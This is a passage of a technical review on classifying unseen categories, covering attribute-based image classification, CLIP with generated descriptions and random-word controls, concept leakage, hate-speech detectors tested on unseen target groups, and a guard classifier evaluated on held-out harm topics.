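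When the attributes are weak, abstaining on unclear cases can leave most of the work to people. In the worst-case population of harmful and benign requests above, only the pattern with all three attributes gave fairly clear evidence. It appeared in 25% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones. A classifier that answered only for this pattern would have a risk of 5 / 30, or about 17%, instead of 40%, but it would cover just 15% of requests and leave the rest to people.

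Leaving uncertain pictures unclassified also requires a method to be more accurate when it is more confident. Song and colleagues tested five existing methods on animals, objects and birds. Limiting a method to the pictures it was most confident about should have lowered its error rate, but in many cases, especially on the objects and birds, it didn't.

The researchers blame the list of attributes. A picture may match a signature closely on every named attribute and still differ in a way the table doesn't record, in which case confidence based on the match will be too high. So they had their system learn additional, unnamed attributes, which they call residual attributes, from the seen classes. Training favours those that help to distinguish the seen classes and that the named attributes can't predict.

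The unseen classes have no values for the residual attributes, so the system can't use these to choose a category. It uses them to check its choice, in three steps:

1. Compare the picture with every seen class on the named attributes.
2. Compare it with every seen class on the residual attributes.
3. Raise the confidence if the two lists of similarities agree, and lower it if they don't.

If both lists show that the extortion letter resembles violence strongly and fraud less so, the named attributes seem to have captured what matters. If the residual attributes instead show a resemblance only to fraud, the letter has some property that the table doesn't describe, and the system should be more willing to abstain.

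This gave a better balance of risk and coverage than most existing methods. One of them, a deep network, did better on birds but much worse on objects. For objects, the best setting gave no weight to the match with the signature and used only the agreement between the two lists. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even their method was far from ideal. Their results may also be somewhat inflated, because they used an older split in which the image network had already been trained on several of the "unseen" objects.

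Abstaining helps least when attributes always occurred together in training. The tie between polar bear and walrus is easy to notice because the two best scores are equal. But *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (2016) gives the example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and white cats. It would label a white dog a cat with high confidence, so a confidence threshold wouldn't stop the error. A residual attribute for the animal's shape might, but training is unlikely to produce one because colour already separates the training pictures perfectly. A few labelled pictures of white dogs would expose the mistake, just as the 29 pictures of skis without a person made it possible to measure how much the classifier relied on people.

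## Written descriptions in place of attribute tables

Because attribute tables take so much work to fill in, researchers have tried using text instead. The earliest approach described here kept the table and predicted its entries.

### Predicting the attributes from a name

Al-Halah, Tapaswi and Stiefelhagen (2016), in *Recovering the Missing Link*, gave their system only the name of each unseen class. They started from word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that a network learns from Wikipedia by predicting which words appear near one another. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. With *c* for the vector of a class name and *a* for that of an attribute name, the probability that the class has the attribute is

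p = σ(*c*ᵀ*Ra*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The system learns the weights *R* from the rows of the seen classes, with separate weights for each group of related attributes, such as colours or habitats. This is the label-embedding score again, with a class name where the picture used to be.

About 79% of the predicted yes-or-no entries for the ten unseen animals matched the hand-made table. Yet Direct Attribute Prediction named 67.5% of the pictures correctly with the predicted entries and only 59.5% with the hand-made ones. One reason is that the system leaves out uncertain attributes, but keeping them all lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so most of the advantage has no tested explanation. On the objects collection, accuracy was 37% with either table.

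Al-Halah and colleagues also described one collection's classes with another's attributes. When they described the animals using only the attributes of the objects collection, accuracy was 10.4%, about the same as guessing. The predicted attributes were mostly correct, but they were ones like "eye", "head" and "leg", which nearly all the animals share. When they added the animal attributes to the objects' own, accuracy on the objects rose from 37.0% to 49.0%, probably because about half of the unseen objects were animals.

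### Matching a picture to a caption

CLIP uses no attribute table. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes how OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures with their captions. Each training step compares every picture with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of all the others.

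To classify a picture, the system writes a caption for each candidate, such as "a photo of a zebra", and chooses the one most similar to the picture. It represents the picture and each caption as lists of numbers scaled to length 1, so the similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, using two numbers instead of several hundred, suppose the picture is (0.6, 0.8), the zebra caption is (0.8, 0.6) and the horse caption is (1, 0). The zebra caption scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the horse caption scores 0.6, so the system chooses "zebra".

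Adding a class takes one new caption and no training. The caption can contain a name, a description or both, although a name helps only if it appeared in training captions for the right kind of picture.

### Asking whether a sentence follows

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, classified text by turning each label into a hypothesis and asking whether the text entails it, meaning that someone who accepts the text should also accept the hypothesis. They trained BERT, an early language model, on sentence pairs that people had already marked for entailment and that were unrelated to the test labels.

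For the request for help with the extortion letter, the model might give the hypothesis "this text is about extortion" an entailment probability of 0.85. It might give "this text is about fraud" 0.40 and "this text is about gardening" 0.01. The system then labels the request "extortion" because that hypothesis has the highest probability.

Yin and colleagues made two hypotheses for each label, one from its name and one from its dictionary definition, and accepted the label if the text entailed either. The definition can help when the name is obscure. The same procedure works for an attribute ("this text threatens somebody") or a whole concept. A policy given to a guard classifier is the same kind of description, but much longer.

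They also tested the model after further training on half of the labels. For this test they used a stricter rule for accepting seen labels, for the same reason that Chao and colleagues subtracted a constant from the scores of seen classes.

### Classification by description

A class name leaves the attributes implicit. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, made them explicit again by asking GPT-3, a language model, which visual features distinguish each class in a photo. They then had CLIP compare the picture with each feature and averaged the results:

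score(*c*, *x*) = (1 / |*D*(*c*)|) × Σ φ(*d*, *x*), summed over the descriptions *d* in *D*(*c*).

Here *D*(*c*) is the list of descriptions for class *c*, and φ is CLIP's similarity between a description and the picture. If a picture scores 0.31 for a zebra's stripes, 0.27 for its mane and 0.26 for its four legs, its score for the zebra class is their average, 0.28. A missing feature lowers the average but doesn't rule the class out, so a close-up of a zebra's head can still be classified as a zebra.

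Menon and Vondrick included the class name in each description, as in "zebra, which has black and white stripes", because the meaning of a description depends on the class. For example, a tail that is long for a mouse would be short for an elephant.

With the smallest of four versions of CLIP, descriptions raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.5% to 63.0% and on satellite pictures from 43.8% to 48.9%, but accuracy on birds rose by only 0.6 points. The largest version still gained 3.2 points on ImageNet.

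Some of GPT-3's descriptions were useless for recognising pictures. It described the taste and smell of jackfruit, and it described "Vespa", a scooter in ImageNet, as a wasp. CLIP also made mistakes, matching "a large, stocky cat" to stock photos of jaguars.

A smaller experiment tests unseen categories more directly. Menon and Vondrick added a few pictures each of Wordle, the word game, and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Both became widely known only after CLIP's training. Using the names, CLIP found none of the Wordle pictures among its ten best matches and 10% of the *Ever Given* ones. With GPT-3's descriptions, it found all of them. CLIP had presumably already learned to recognise container ships and grids of letters, so the descriptions identified new classes through familiar attributes, though the experiment covered only two classes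 and a handful of pictures.

### The random-word control

The main results have another possible explanation. The class name appears in every description, so the system compares the picture with the name several times in slightly different wording. Averaging those comparisons could raise accuracy even if the rest of each description contributed nothing.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words and characters. "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape" became something like "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud". Each class got 30 of these random descriptions. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest version of CLIP.

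| Pictures | Name only | GPT-3 descriptions | Random words and characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.0% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet, newer test pictures | 54.7% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Birds | 51.3% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Satellite | 40.8% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Places | 39.1% | 40.5% | 40.6% |
| Food | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Pets | 85.1% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Textures | 43.2% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| Average | 57.3% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

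On average, random text did as well as the descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The table also shows that the gain from descriptions depends on the baseline prompt. Menon and Vondrick measured a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet over a prompt that scored 58.5%, but the gain is about one point over "A photo of a …", which scores 62.0%.

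Roth and colleagues concluded that averaging over several prompts was the main cause of the improvement. They also tested using each class's best-matching description instead of the average, which scored 54.7% over 11 collections, slightly below the 55.0% for names alone. This result is weaker evidence, since the best match may be a feature that many classes share, such as four legs.

Two other results show that the content of the descriptions did affect CLIP's answers. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the whole list written for another class, average accuracy fell to 55.0%, more than two points below names alone. The lists often contained words specific to their own class, so a swapped list would point CLIP towards the wrong answer. Real descriptions also changed more of CLIP's answers than random text did, for better and for worse, even where overall accuracy was similar.

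The content of the descriptions seems to help only a little, however. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to the best version with random text raised average accuracy from 59.5% to 60.2%, but brought no gain on three further collections. On cars, descriptions reduced accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%. Roth and colleagues suspect that different BMW models received the same generic BMW description, which would be like giving several classes nearly the same signature.

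Naming the broad class helped more than listing details. For example, "A photo of a breed: a boxer" makes clear that the boxer is a dog. Adding a word like "breed" to the plain name raised the average to 59.0%, above the average with GPT-3's descriptions. On satellite pictures, adding just the phrase "land use" raised the result by 8 points.

So the higher accuracy reported in 2022 is not good evidence that CLIP recognised classes by their attributes. But the control doesn't undermine the Wordle result, because in that case the name gave CLIP almost nothing to average.

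### Taking the name away

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, replied with a test in which the class name appears once and every other description omits it, so repeating the name in different wording cannot raise the score. In this test, adding descriptions taken straight from a language model raised the score by only 0.1 points over the name alone on ImageNet and on birds, and by 2.4 on satellite pictures.

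They then selected the five descriptions that best separated each class from its closest rivals, according to CLIP's scores on labelled pictures. For example, "sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" applies to both. The selected descriptions gained 2.1 points over the class name on birds and 9 on satellite pictures. However, choosing them required labelled examples of the classes, which an unseen class lacks.

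Ma and colleagues also gave the class name no weight. Random descriptions then scored 0.08% on ImageNet, a language model's descriptions 11.7% and the selected ones 50.1%. The 50.1% is inflated because that system had already used class names to narrow the choice to three candidates, and guessing among three can score up to 33%. The 11.7% is more informative. It is over a hundred times better than guessing among 1,000 classes, but far below the 61.9% scored with the name alone.

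Longer texts give a similar result. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) gave CLIP a document about each class and compared it with EmDepart, a model designed to learn from such documents.

| | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, name only | 92.0% | 54.1% |
| CLIP, document with name | 92.2% | 57.6% |
| CLIP, document without name | 47.2% | 14.1% |
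| EmDepart, document with name | 84.8% | 51.9% |
| EmDepart, document without name | 68.5% | 43.2% |

Removing the name lowered CLIP's score on birds by 43 points and EmDepart's by only 9, so the documents contained much more usable information about the birds than CLIP extracted. For a new kind of harm with an unfamiliar name, a model trained to use descriptions seems the better choice, even though CLIP scores higher when the name is familiar.

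### Filtering and refining descriptions

More recent work mostly tries to write or choose better descriptions. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) reports that CLIP's first answer is right for 51% of bird pictures, while the right answer is among its first five for 83%. Descriptions that compare a class with the most similar classes could therefore raise the first figure substantially. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) keeps only the descriptions it estimates to be most informative and reports higher accuracy than earlier description methods.

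Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a test that random words would fail. They removed the class names, represented each picture by its similarity to every description, and checked whether pictures that were close by this measure were also close in a separate image network's representation. Random descriptions did much worse than real ones on this test, despite similar classification accuracy. Descriptions that a language model revised over several rounds, using feedback from the pictures, did at least as well as GPT-3's first attempts. Plain class names did best, which fits the results without names.

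*[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) replaced a fixed "A photo of a …" caption with descriptions written by GPT-5.4. Accuracy improved on several of nine datasets, but overall it was comparable to that with the fixed caption. The main obstacle is now more likely to be CLIP's limited ability to use the descriptions than their quality, since GPT-5.4 is a far better language model than GPT-3.

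### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The results with random words showed that a classifier can be given attributes but get its accuracy from something else. The same problem occurs in concept bottleneck models, which are designed to predict the label from attributes alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as an encoder *g*, which turns the input *x* into attribute values (called concepts), followed by a classifier *f*, which turns those values into a label, so the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Direct Attribute Prediction has the same structure.

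Graded values weaken the restriction. Suppose a guard has a detector for "seeks money". A fraud request and an invoice reminder both seek money, so the detector is right to score both highly, say 0.95 for the fraud and 0.75 for the reminder. But if the classifier flags everything above 0.85, it can use the same score to separate the harmful request from the harmless one. This use of extra information in a concept's value is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict that somebody is male.

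Leakage matters for unseen categories because the extra information comes from the labelled ones. The money detector might return higher values for fraud because fraud requests mention bank passwords. An extortion letter seeks money without mentioning bank passwords, so it would get 0.75 and pass. The detector's accuracy wouldn't reveal the leakage, since it is perfect in this example. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning.

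One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every value to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before the classifier receives it. Both requests would then get a 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that yes-or-no values still leak, though less. A detector's mistakes can depend on the label, for example if it misses the money in reminders more often than in fraud.

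*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than their true values do. Leakage was 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck and about 0.10 for two designs with richer concept representations. A fourth design scored almost 0, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts. The comparison used one training run per design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

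Some researchers doubt that leakage should always be removed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting some models to their named concepts can reduce accuracy substantially. If the attribute table has no column for "takes what belongs to someone else", a guard may be able to recognise copyright violation only through leaked information. How well that information carries over to unlabelled categories depends on whether it belongs to the concept of harm or only to the labelled examples, and neither accuracy on labelled categories nor a leakage score can distinguish the two.

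Controls with meaningless concepts have also spread to this field. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases as a baseline, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) builds bottlenecks from random strings and from phrases in Wikipedia's article on Roman law. If an image classifier does nearly as well with phrases about Roman law as with "striped" and "four-legged", its accuracy can't come from the meaning of those words. The same test could show whether a guard with named attributes recognises a held-out harm, for which it has no labels, better with the real names than with meaningless ones.

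## Hate speech against groups missing from the training data

Hate speech is convenient for testing recognition of unseen categories because several datasets record which group each post attacks. Researchers can treat hate against each group, such as Muslims or women, as a category and hold out one group at a time. New categories also arise in practice. *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of virologists, who became targets during the COVID-19 pandemic.

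Some attributes of hate speech could apply to any group. A post may compare people to vermin, threaten them, call them by a slur or demand their removal from the country. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which annotators marked such attributes in the text. In "artists are parasites", for example, "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison, but the sentence doesn't count as hate speech under the paper's definition because being an artist is not a protected characteristic.

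Other attributes are specific to one group. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) found words that are unusually common in hate speech against particular groups, including "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. Containing a slur is a shared attribute, but most slurs refer to one group, so a classifier that has memorised the slurs for one group may recognise none of those for another.

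### Ten groups, compared pair by pair

Yoder and colleagues drew posts from four English-language datasets and built a separate collection for each of ten groups. About 30% of the posts in each were hateful. They trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on one collection at a time and tested it on all ten. The table gives F1 on hateful posts, in per cent, for six of the groups.

| Trained on hate against | Black people | Latinx people | Jews | Muslims, Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
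|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78.2 | 48.4 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| Latinx people | 39.4 | 68.2 | 35.5 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| Jews | 21.2 | 18.3 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
| Muslims, Arabs | 38.6 | 40.8 | 57.3 | 77.0 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22.2 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 72.4 | 29.1 |
| Women | 48.5 | 36.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 57.3 | 70.1 |

Across all ten groups, F1 averaged 69% when the training and test posts attacked the same group and 32% when they didn't. Flagging every post would give an F1 of about 46% (30% precision and 100% recall), and only 10 of the 90 pairs of different groups did better than that. The other 80 results don't necessarily mean the classifiers are useless, since a lower threshold might improve some of them a good deal, but F1 alone isn't enough to tell how many.

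Transfer was strongest between groups in the same demographic category. A classifier trained on hate against women scored 57.3% on hate against LGBTQ+ people and 58.6% on hate against men, and one trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs scored 57.3% on hate against Jews. When Yoder and colleagues pooled the posts by category, a classifier trained on race and ethnicity scored 73.7% on religion but only 41.8% on gender and sexuality. They suggest that hate speech blurs race and religion, often targeting Muslims and Arabs as one group and Jews on both grounds. But posts that fitted two categories went into both collections, so the 73.7% is not a clean held-out result. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised made less difference than its demographic category.

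Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Training on hate against Muslims and Arabs helped a classifier recognise hate against Jews, but a classifier trained on hate against Jews scored only 25.5% on hate against Muslims and Arabs. The amount of data probably explains some of this. The collection on women was the largest, with 27,960 training posts, and the classifier trained on it did best on other groups, averaging 46%. It scored 58.6% on hate against men, while the classifier trained on men, which had only 1,832 posts, scored 47.2%. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size had a large effect. In support of this, the classifier trained on men averaged 33% on other groups, while the one trained on LGBTQ+ people averaged 21% with almost six times as many posts.

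### Three categories from one dataset

The four datasets that Yoder and colleagues combined define hate speech differently. Ludwig and colleagues avoided this inconsistency by using only HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Its annotators recorded the target group for harmless posts too, so the researchers could separate the groups completely. They kept posts that concerned only race, only religion or only sexual orientation, trained a small recurrent network on one of the three groups, and tested it on the others. The network labelled each post normal, offensive or hateful. The researchers scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

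The network averaged 48.3% on the category it had trained on and 45.0% on the others. This gap of about 3 points is much smaller than the 37-point gap in the experiment with ten groups. One reason is that the network did poorly even on familiar categories, so its score had little room to fall. The choice of harmless posts may also matter. In HateXplain, the harmless training posts concerned the same category as the hateful ones, so the network couldn't separate them just by detecting that a post was about religion. Yoder and colleagues also used harmless posts with no target group, which makes the mention of a group more useful as a clue in training but less useful afterwards.

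The results depended strongly on the training category. Training on race gave 50% to 52% on the other two categories, while training on sexual orientation gave 36% to 39%. Ludwig and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of posts, since race had the most and sexual orientation the fewest.

### Sexism, racism and what a dataset really covers

In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) trained models on four collections of tweets about sexism, two about racism and immigrants, or all six. The table gives macro F1 for T5, a general-purpose language model. The last column gives the estimated score of a classifier that flags nothing, based on the share of hateful tweets in each collection.

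| Test tweets | Trained on sexism | Trained on racism | Trained on both | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 93.3% | 40.8% | 93.2% | 35% |
| Sexism | 85.1% | 44.9% | 87.9% | 44% |
| Racism | 46.5% | 86.8% | 85.4% | 46% |

There was almost no transfer in either direction. The labels may have contributed to this. Two of the sexism datasets cover only misogyny, so a racist tweet in them is labelled "normal", and a model trained on them may learn to classify racism as normal. A company that labels only fraud and treats everything else as harmless would create the same problem for extortion.

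A further test used 6,196 tweets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, irony or hints and contains few obvious words for a classifier to detect. A model trained on one "racism" collection recognised 40% of the tweets against Muslims, but only 2.4% of those against Black people and 1.3% of those against immigrants. Bourgeade and colleagues conclude that the model learned almost exclusively about Muslims from this collection. A category's name therefore doesn't always show which groups its training examples cover.

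A model trained on hate against immigrants seemed to transfer much better, recognising 70% of the tweets against Muslims and 52% of those against Black people. But all these test tweets were hateful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The same model's macro F1 was only 38.7% on test tweets from its own collection, so it may simply have flagged too many tweets as hateful.

### When the mention of a group counts as hate

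A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text because it mentions a group. If most training posts that mention Muslims are hateful, the classifier learns to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate, much as a wheel classifier can learn to detect metallic surfaces instead of wheels.

The same shortcut can cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for mentioning a group that was targeted in its training data and 1.5 for a comparison to vermin, and flags anything above 1.8. "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup" gets 2 points, so the classifier flags it. A post calling Mongolians rats gets only 1.5 if the training data contained no hate against Mongolians, so it passes. A hateful post that makes the same comparison about Muslims gets 3.5 and is flagged, so the classifier can score very well when tested on hate against familiar groups.

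Jin et al. (2025) found this bias in widely used industrial and academic detectors, which scored text as more hateful merely because it mentioned certain groups. The detectors also tended to confuse hate with negative emotion, so they could flag text by someone angry about hate speech, quite possibly a member of the targeted group.

False alarms remain common with recent language models. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,838 texts about 34 groups, written by six language models and labelled by people. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label the same texts. The model recognised 92% of the hateful texts but also labelled 748 of the harmless ones (about 18%) as hateful. These results don't prove that mentioning a group caused the false alarms. Testing that would require matching texts that differ only in the group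 they mention.

### Attempted remedies

Ludwig and colleagues tried three remedies that use unlabelled posts about the new category:

- MixUp blends the network's internal representations of two posts, along with their labels, and trains on the result.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell which category a post concerns. The main network learns features that make this impossible.
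- Curriculum labelling has the network label the new posts itself. It adds the labels it is most confident about to the training data, starts training again and repeats the process with more posts.

They compared these with the simpler measure of adding copies of the labelled posts translated into another language and back, and showing the network each label equally often. The three remedies in the table also include this measure.

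| Training | Familiar category | New category |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.3% | 45.0% |
| Translated copies, balanced labels | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| MixUp | 51.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training | 51.7% | 49.6% |
| Curriculum labelling | 52.5% | 49.8% |

Curriculum labelling improved the score on new categories by 4.8 points, but about half of that came from the translated copies and balanced labels. In one case, after the network had adapted from race to religion, the phrase "hate jews" made it less confident that a post was hateful. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this error to wrong labels that the network had generated and then trained on. They considered none of the results good enough for reliable use by law enforcement.

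Other remedies deal with vocabulary. *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022) finds terms specific to the training source that the classifier associates with hate, then penalises the classifier for relying on them. This consistently improved results on the new source. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) instead collects hateful terms from unlabelled posts in the new source and inserts them into the structure of known hate speech to create new training examples.

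These methods require posts from the new source, so somebody has to notice the new target first. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* addresses groups that nobody has identified yet by training filters that remove features related to the target. This should weaken the shortcut, but a classifier still needs some information about the target. Under the definition that Calabrese and colleagues use, it has to distinguish a post that calls immigrants parasites from one that calls artists parasites.

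Labelled examples of the missing category remain the most dependable remedy, although adding them means the category is no longer unseen. In the experiment by Bourgeade and colleagues, models trained on both sexism and racism scored close to the specialised models on both.

### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

The scores from 2022 and 2023 come from models that are small by current standards. Calabrese and colleagues tested whether two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, treat a threat as the same attribute regardless of its target.

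When trained to mark threats in real posts, Gemma had an F1 of 73.8% on other posts from the same dataset but 56.6% on synthetic posts that put familiar threats into unfamiliar contexts. For instance, it recognised "should be shot" in a post attacking lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. When trained instead on synthetic posts in which every threat occurred equally often with every target, it scored 76.1% on synthetic posts and 73.0% on real ones. Balancing the data therefore made threat detection transfer much better between contexts, without the drawback of hiding the target from the model.

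The benefit was smaller on the full task of classifying posts. Calabrese and colleagues built eight tests with new combinations of targets and expressions, some involving groups absent from the training data, such as Mongolians, Ukrainians and veterans. Models trained only on real posts scored 46% to 47% on these tests, compared with over 75% on the ordinary test set. Replacing three quarters of the training posts with balanced synthetic ones raised the scores on the new tests to between 49% and 50%. Unseen groups don't explain the whole drop, because the tests also contain new expressions, and an expert judged the labels correct on only 76% of the posts checked. With the balanced data, models that classified posts from the attributes they had marked also became more likely to flag harmless posts that quoted hateful remarks to object to them.

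Prompting a large model without further training avoids relying on a narrow labelled dataset. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) tested this in eight languages other than English. Prompted models did worse than smaller, specially trained ones on most real-world datasets, but generalised better on functional tests, which check individual abilities. On the HateBench texts, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 86.5%, level with the best specialised detector in the original comparison, but its scores varied by group, from 75% for Asian people to 96% for Christians.

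*PersonaHate* (2026) reports a narrower range for Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, which scored between 78.3% for sexuality and 89.6% for religion on HateBench texts. This 11-point gap is much smaller than the 37-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar groups in 2022, but the two are only loosely comparable because nobody withheld a group from Llama Guard 3 or GPT-5-mini, and both may have trained on labelled hate against every group in the test. Llama Guard 3 also fell from 85.3% to 55.5% on another dataset, so changing the source of the texts can affect scores more than changing the target group.

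Shared attributes are easier to detect for some groups than for others. *Beyond Hate Speech* (2024) tested how well four language models recognise dehumanising language. Only Claude exceeded an F1 of 80%, and the models too often labelled text about some groups as dehumanising.

Current models probably do much better than DistilBERT on groups that their pretraining text discusses at length, but these results don't measure how much of the gap remains. Yoder and colleagues published their ten collections, so someone could repeat the experiment with a current model, training it on one group at a time. Comparing its scores before and after training would also show whether labels for one group make it better or worse at recognising hate against the others.

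## A harmful-prompt classifier trained without four topics

Islam and Surdeanu left out four kinds of harm, whereas the hate speech experiments left out groups of people. They trained a guard classifier without any examples of the four, then tested whether it still labelled prompts about them as unsafe. It did about as well as before on disinformation, fraud and violence, but missed more than half of the prompts about copyright violation.

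### How the classifier works

The classifier, LEG (short for "lightweight explainable guardrail"), labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label. The version in this experiment has 86 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of guards built on 8-billion-parameter language models. It is based on DeBERTa-v3, an encoder, which turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Two simple classifiers use these numbers. One labels each word, and the other labels the whole prompt from a weighted average,

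*v* = Σ αᵢ*h*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers for word *i* and αᵢ is its weight, which the model learns to set. The two classifiers and the encoder train together, so the encoder has to produce numbers that are useful for both tasks.

Existing datasets don't mark which words make a prompt unsafe, so Islam and Surdeanu got word labels from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, these were "hack" and "steal personal data". If GPT-4o-mini accepted the false premise in either question, they discarded its answers and trained on the prompt's label alone. About two thirds of the training prompts got word labels this way.

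Training also relies partly on word counts. A word that occurs 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones gets a score of (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. If the word is unsafe in the current prompt too, the penalty for a mistake on it can be up to 1.8 times the usual one. In "how to kill a computer process", "kill" is safe, so the extra penalty doesn't apply. For a topic missing from the training data, typical words such as "pirated" may have few or no counts.

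### Four topics removed

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, WildGuardMix, which has 86,759 training items and a human-labelled test set. It sorts harmful prompts into 13 named topics and a category for the rest. Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random, removed every training example associated with them and retrained the classifier, still with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". By Rao and colleagues' counts, the four topics make up about a quarter of the harmful synthetic examples.

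The table gives F1 for each topic with and without the topic in training. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Topic | F1, in training | F1, removed | Caught, in training | Caught, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Fraud | 89.9% | 88.9% | 49 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Violence | 98.7% | 100.0% | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Copyright violation | 87.3% | 62.2% | 24 of 31 | 14 of 31 |

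Islam and Surdeanu don't state whether these F1 scores include harmless prompts, but they appear not to. Without harmless prompts, precision would be 1 and F1 would equal 2*R* / (1 + *R*), where *R* is recall. If the classifier caught 14 of the 31 copyright prompts, *R* would be 14/31 and F1 would be 28/45, or 62.2%, which is the published figure. The other seven scores also match whole numbers of caught prompts, given the number of test prompts that Rao and colleagues list for each topic.

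So the changes for fraud and violence amount to one prompt each, which is too small to mean anything, especially since the three people who labelled each test prompt agreed only moderately about which prompts were harmful. The loss of ten copyright prompts is harder to attribute to chance. Islam and Surdeanu call the F1 score of 62.2% "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but F1 makes the result look better than it is, because the classifier caught only 45% of the copyright prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 62%.

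They repeated their main experiments three times with different random seeds, but don't report the number of runs or the spread for this one. It was probably run only once, because the results in all eight cases match whole numbers of prompts, which averages over several runs would rarely do. It also used only one random choice of topics.

The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a false positive rate for the retrained model, which would show how often it flags safe prompts. If the F1 scores cover only unsafe prompts, a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on all four topics. There is no particular reason to suspect this here, since the retrained model missed 17 copyright prompts.

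### Why copyright might be different

One explanation is that copyright requests share few attributes with other harms. A fraud request involves deceiving somebody, and so do many requests for disinformation. Violence involves injury, which also comes up in hate speech and in requests for dangerous advice. A request for the full text of a novel may involve none of these. This is an inference, since Islam and Surdeanu didn't measure which attributes the topics share.

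Their word labels give it some support. Even with copyright in the training data, the classifier's F1 at marking the unsafe words in copyright prompts was only 47.7%, while the other topics ranged from 67.6% to 85.8%. Perhaps few words in a copyright request are unsafe in themselves, so the classifier can carry over little from other topics. Removing copyright from training lowered the copyright score further, to 40.4%.

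The other three topics were also closely related to some that stayed. Removing disinformation left a topic called "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", with nearly 1,500 training examples. Removing fraud left cyberattacks and "encouraging unethical or unsafe actions". Rao and colleagues group copyright with two privacy topics, leaks of personal and organisational secrets, which resemble it less. Some prompts about violence may also have stayed. The dataset includes prompts from older collections, such as one about killing a movie star without getting caught, and Rao and colleagues list topics only for the synthetic prompts, so removing examples by topic could have left prompts like that in place.

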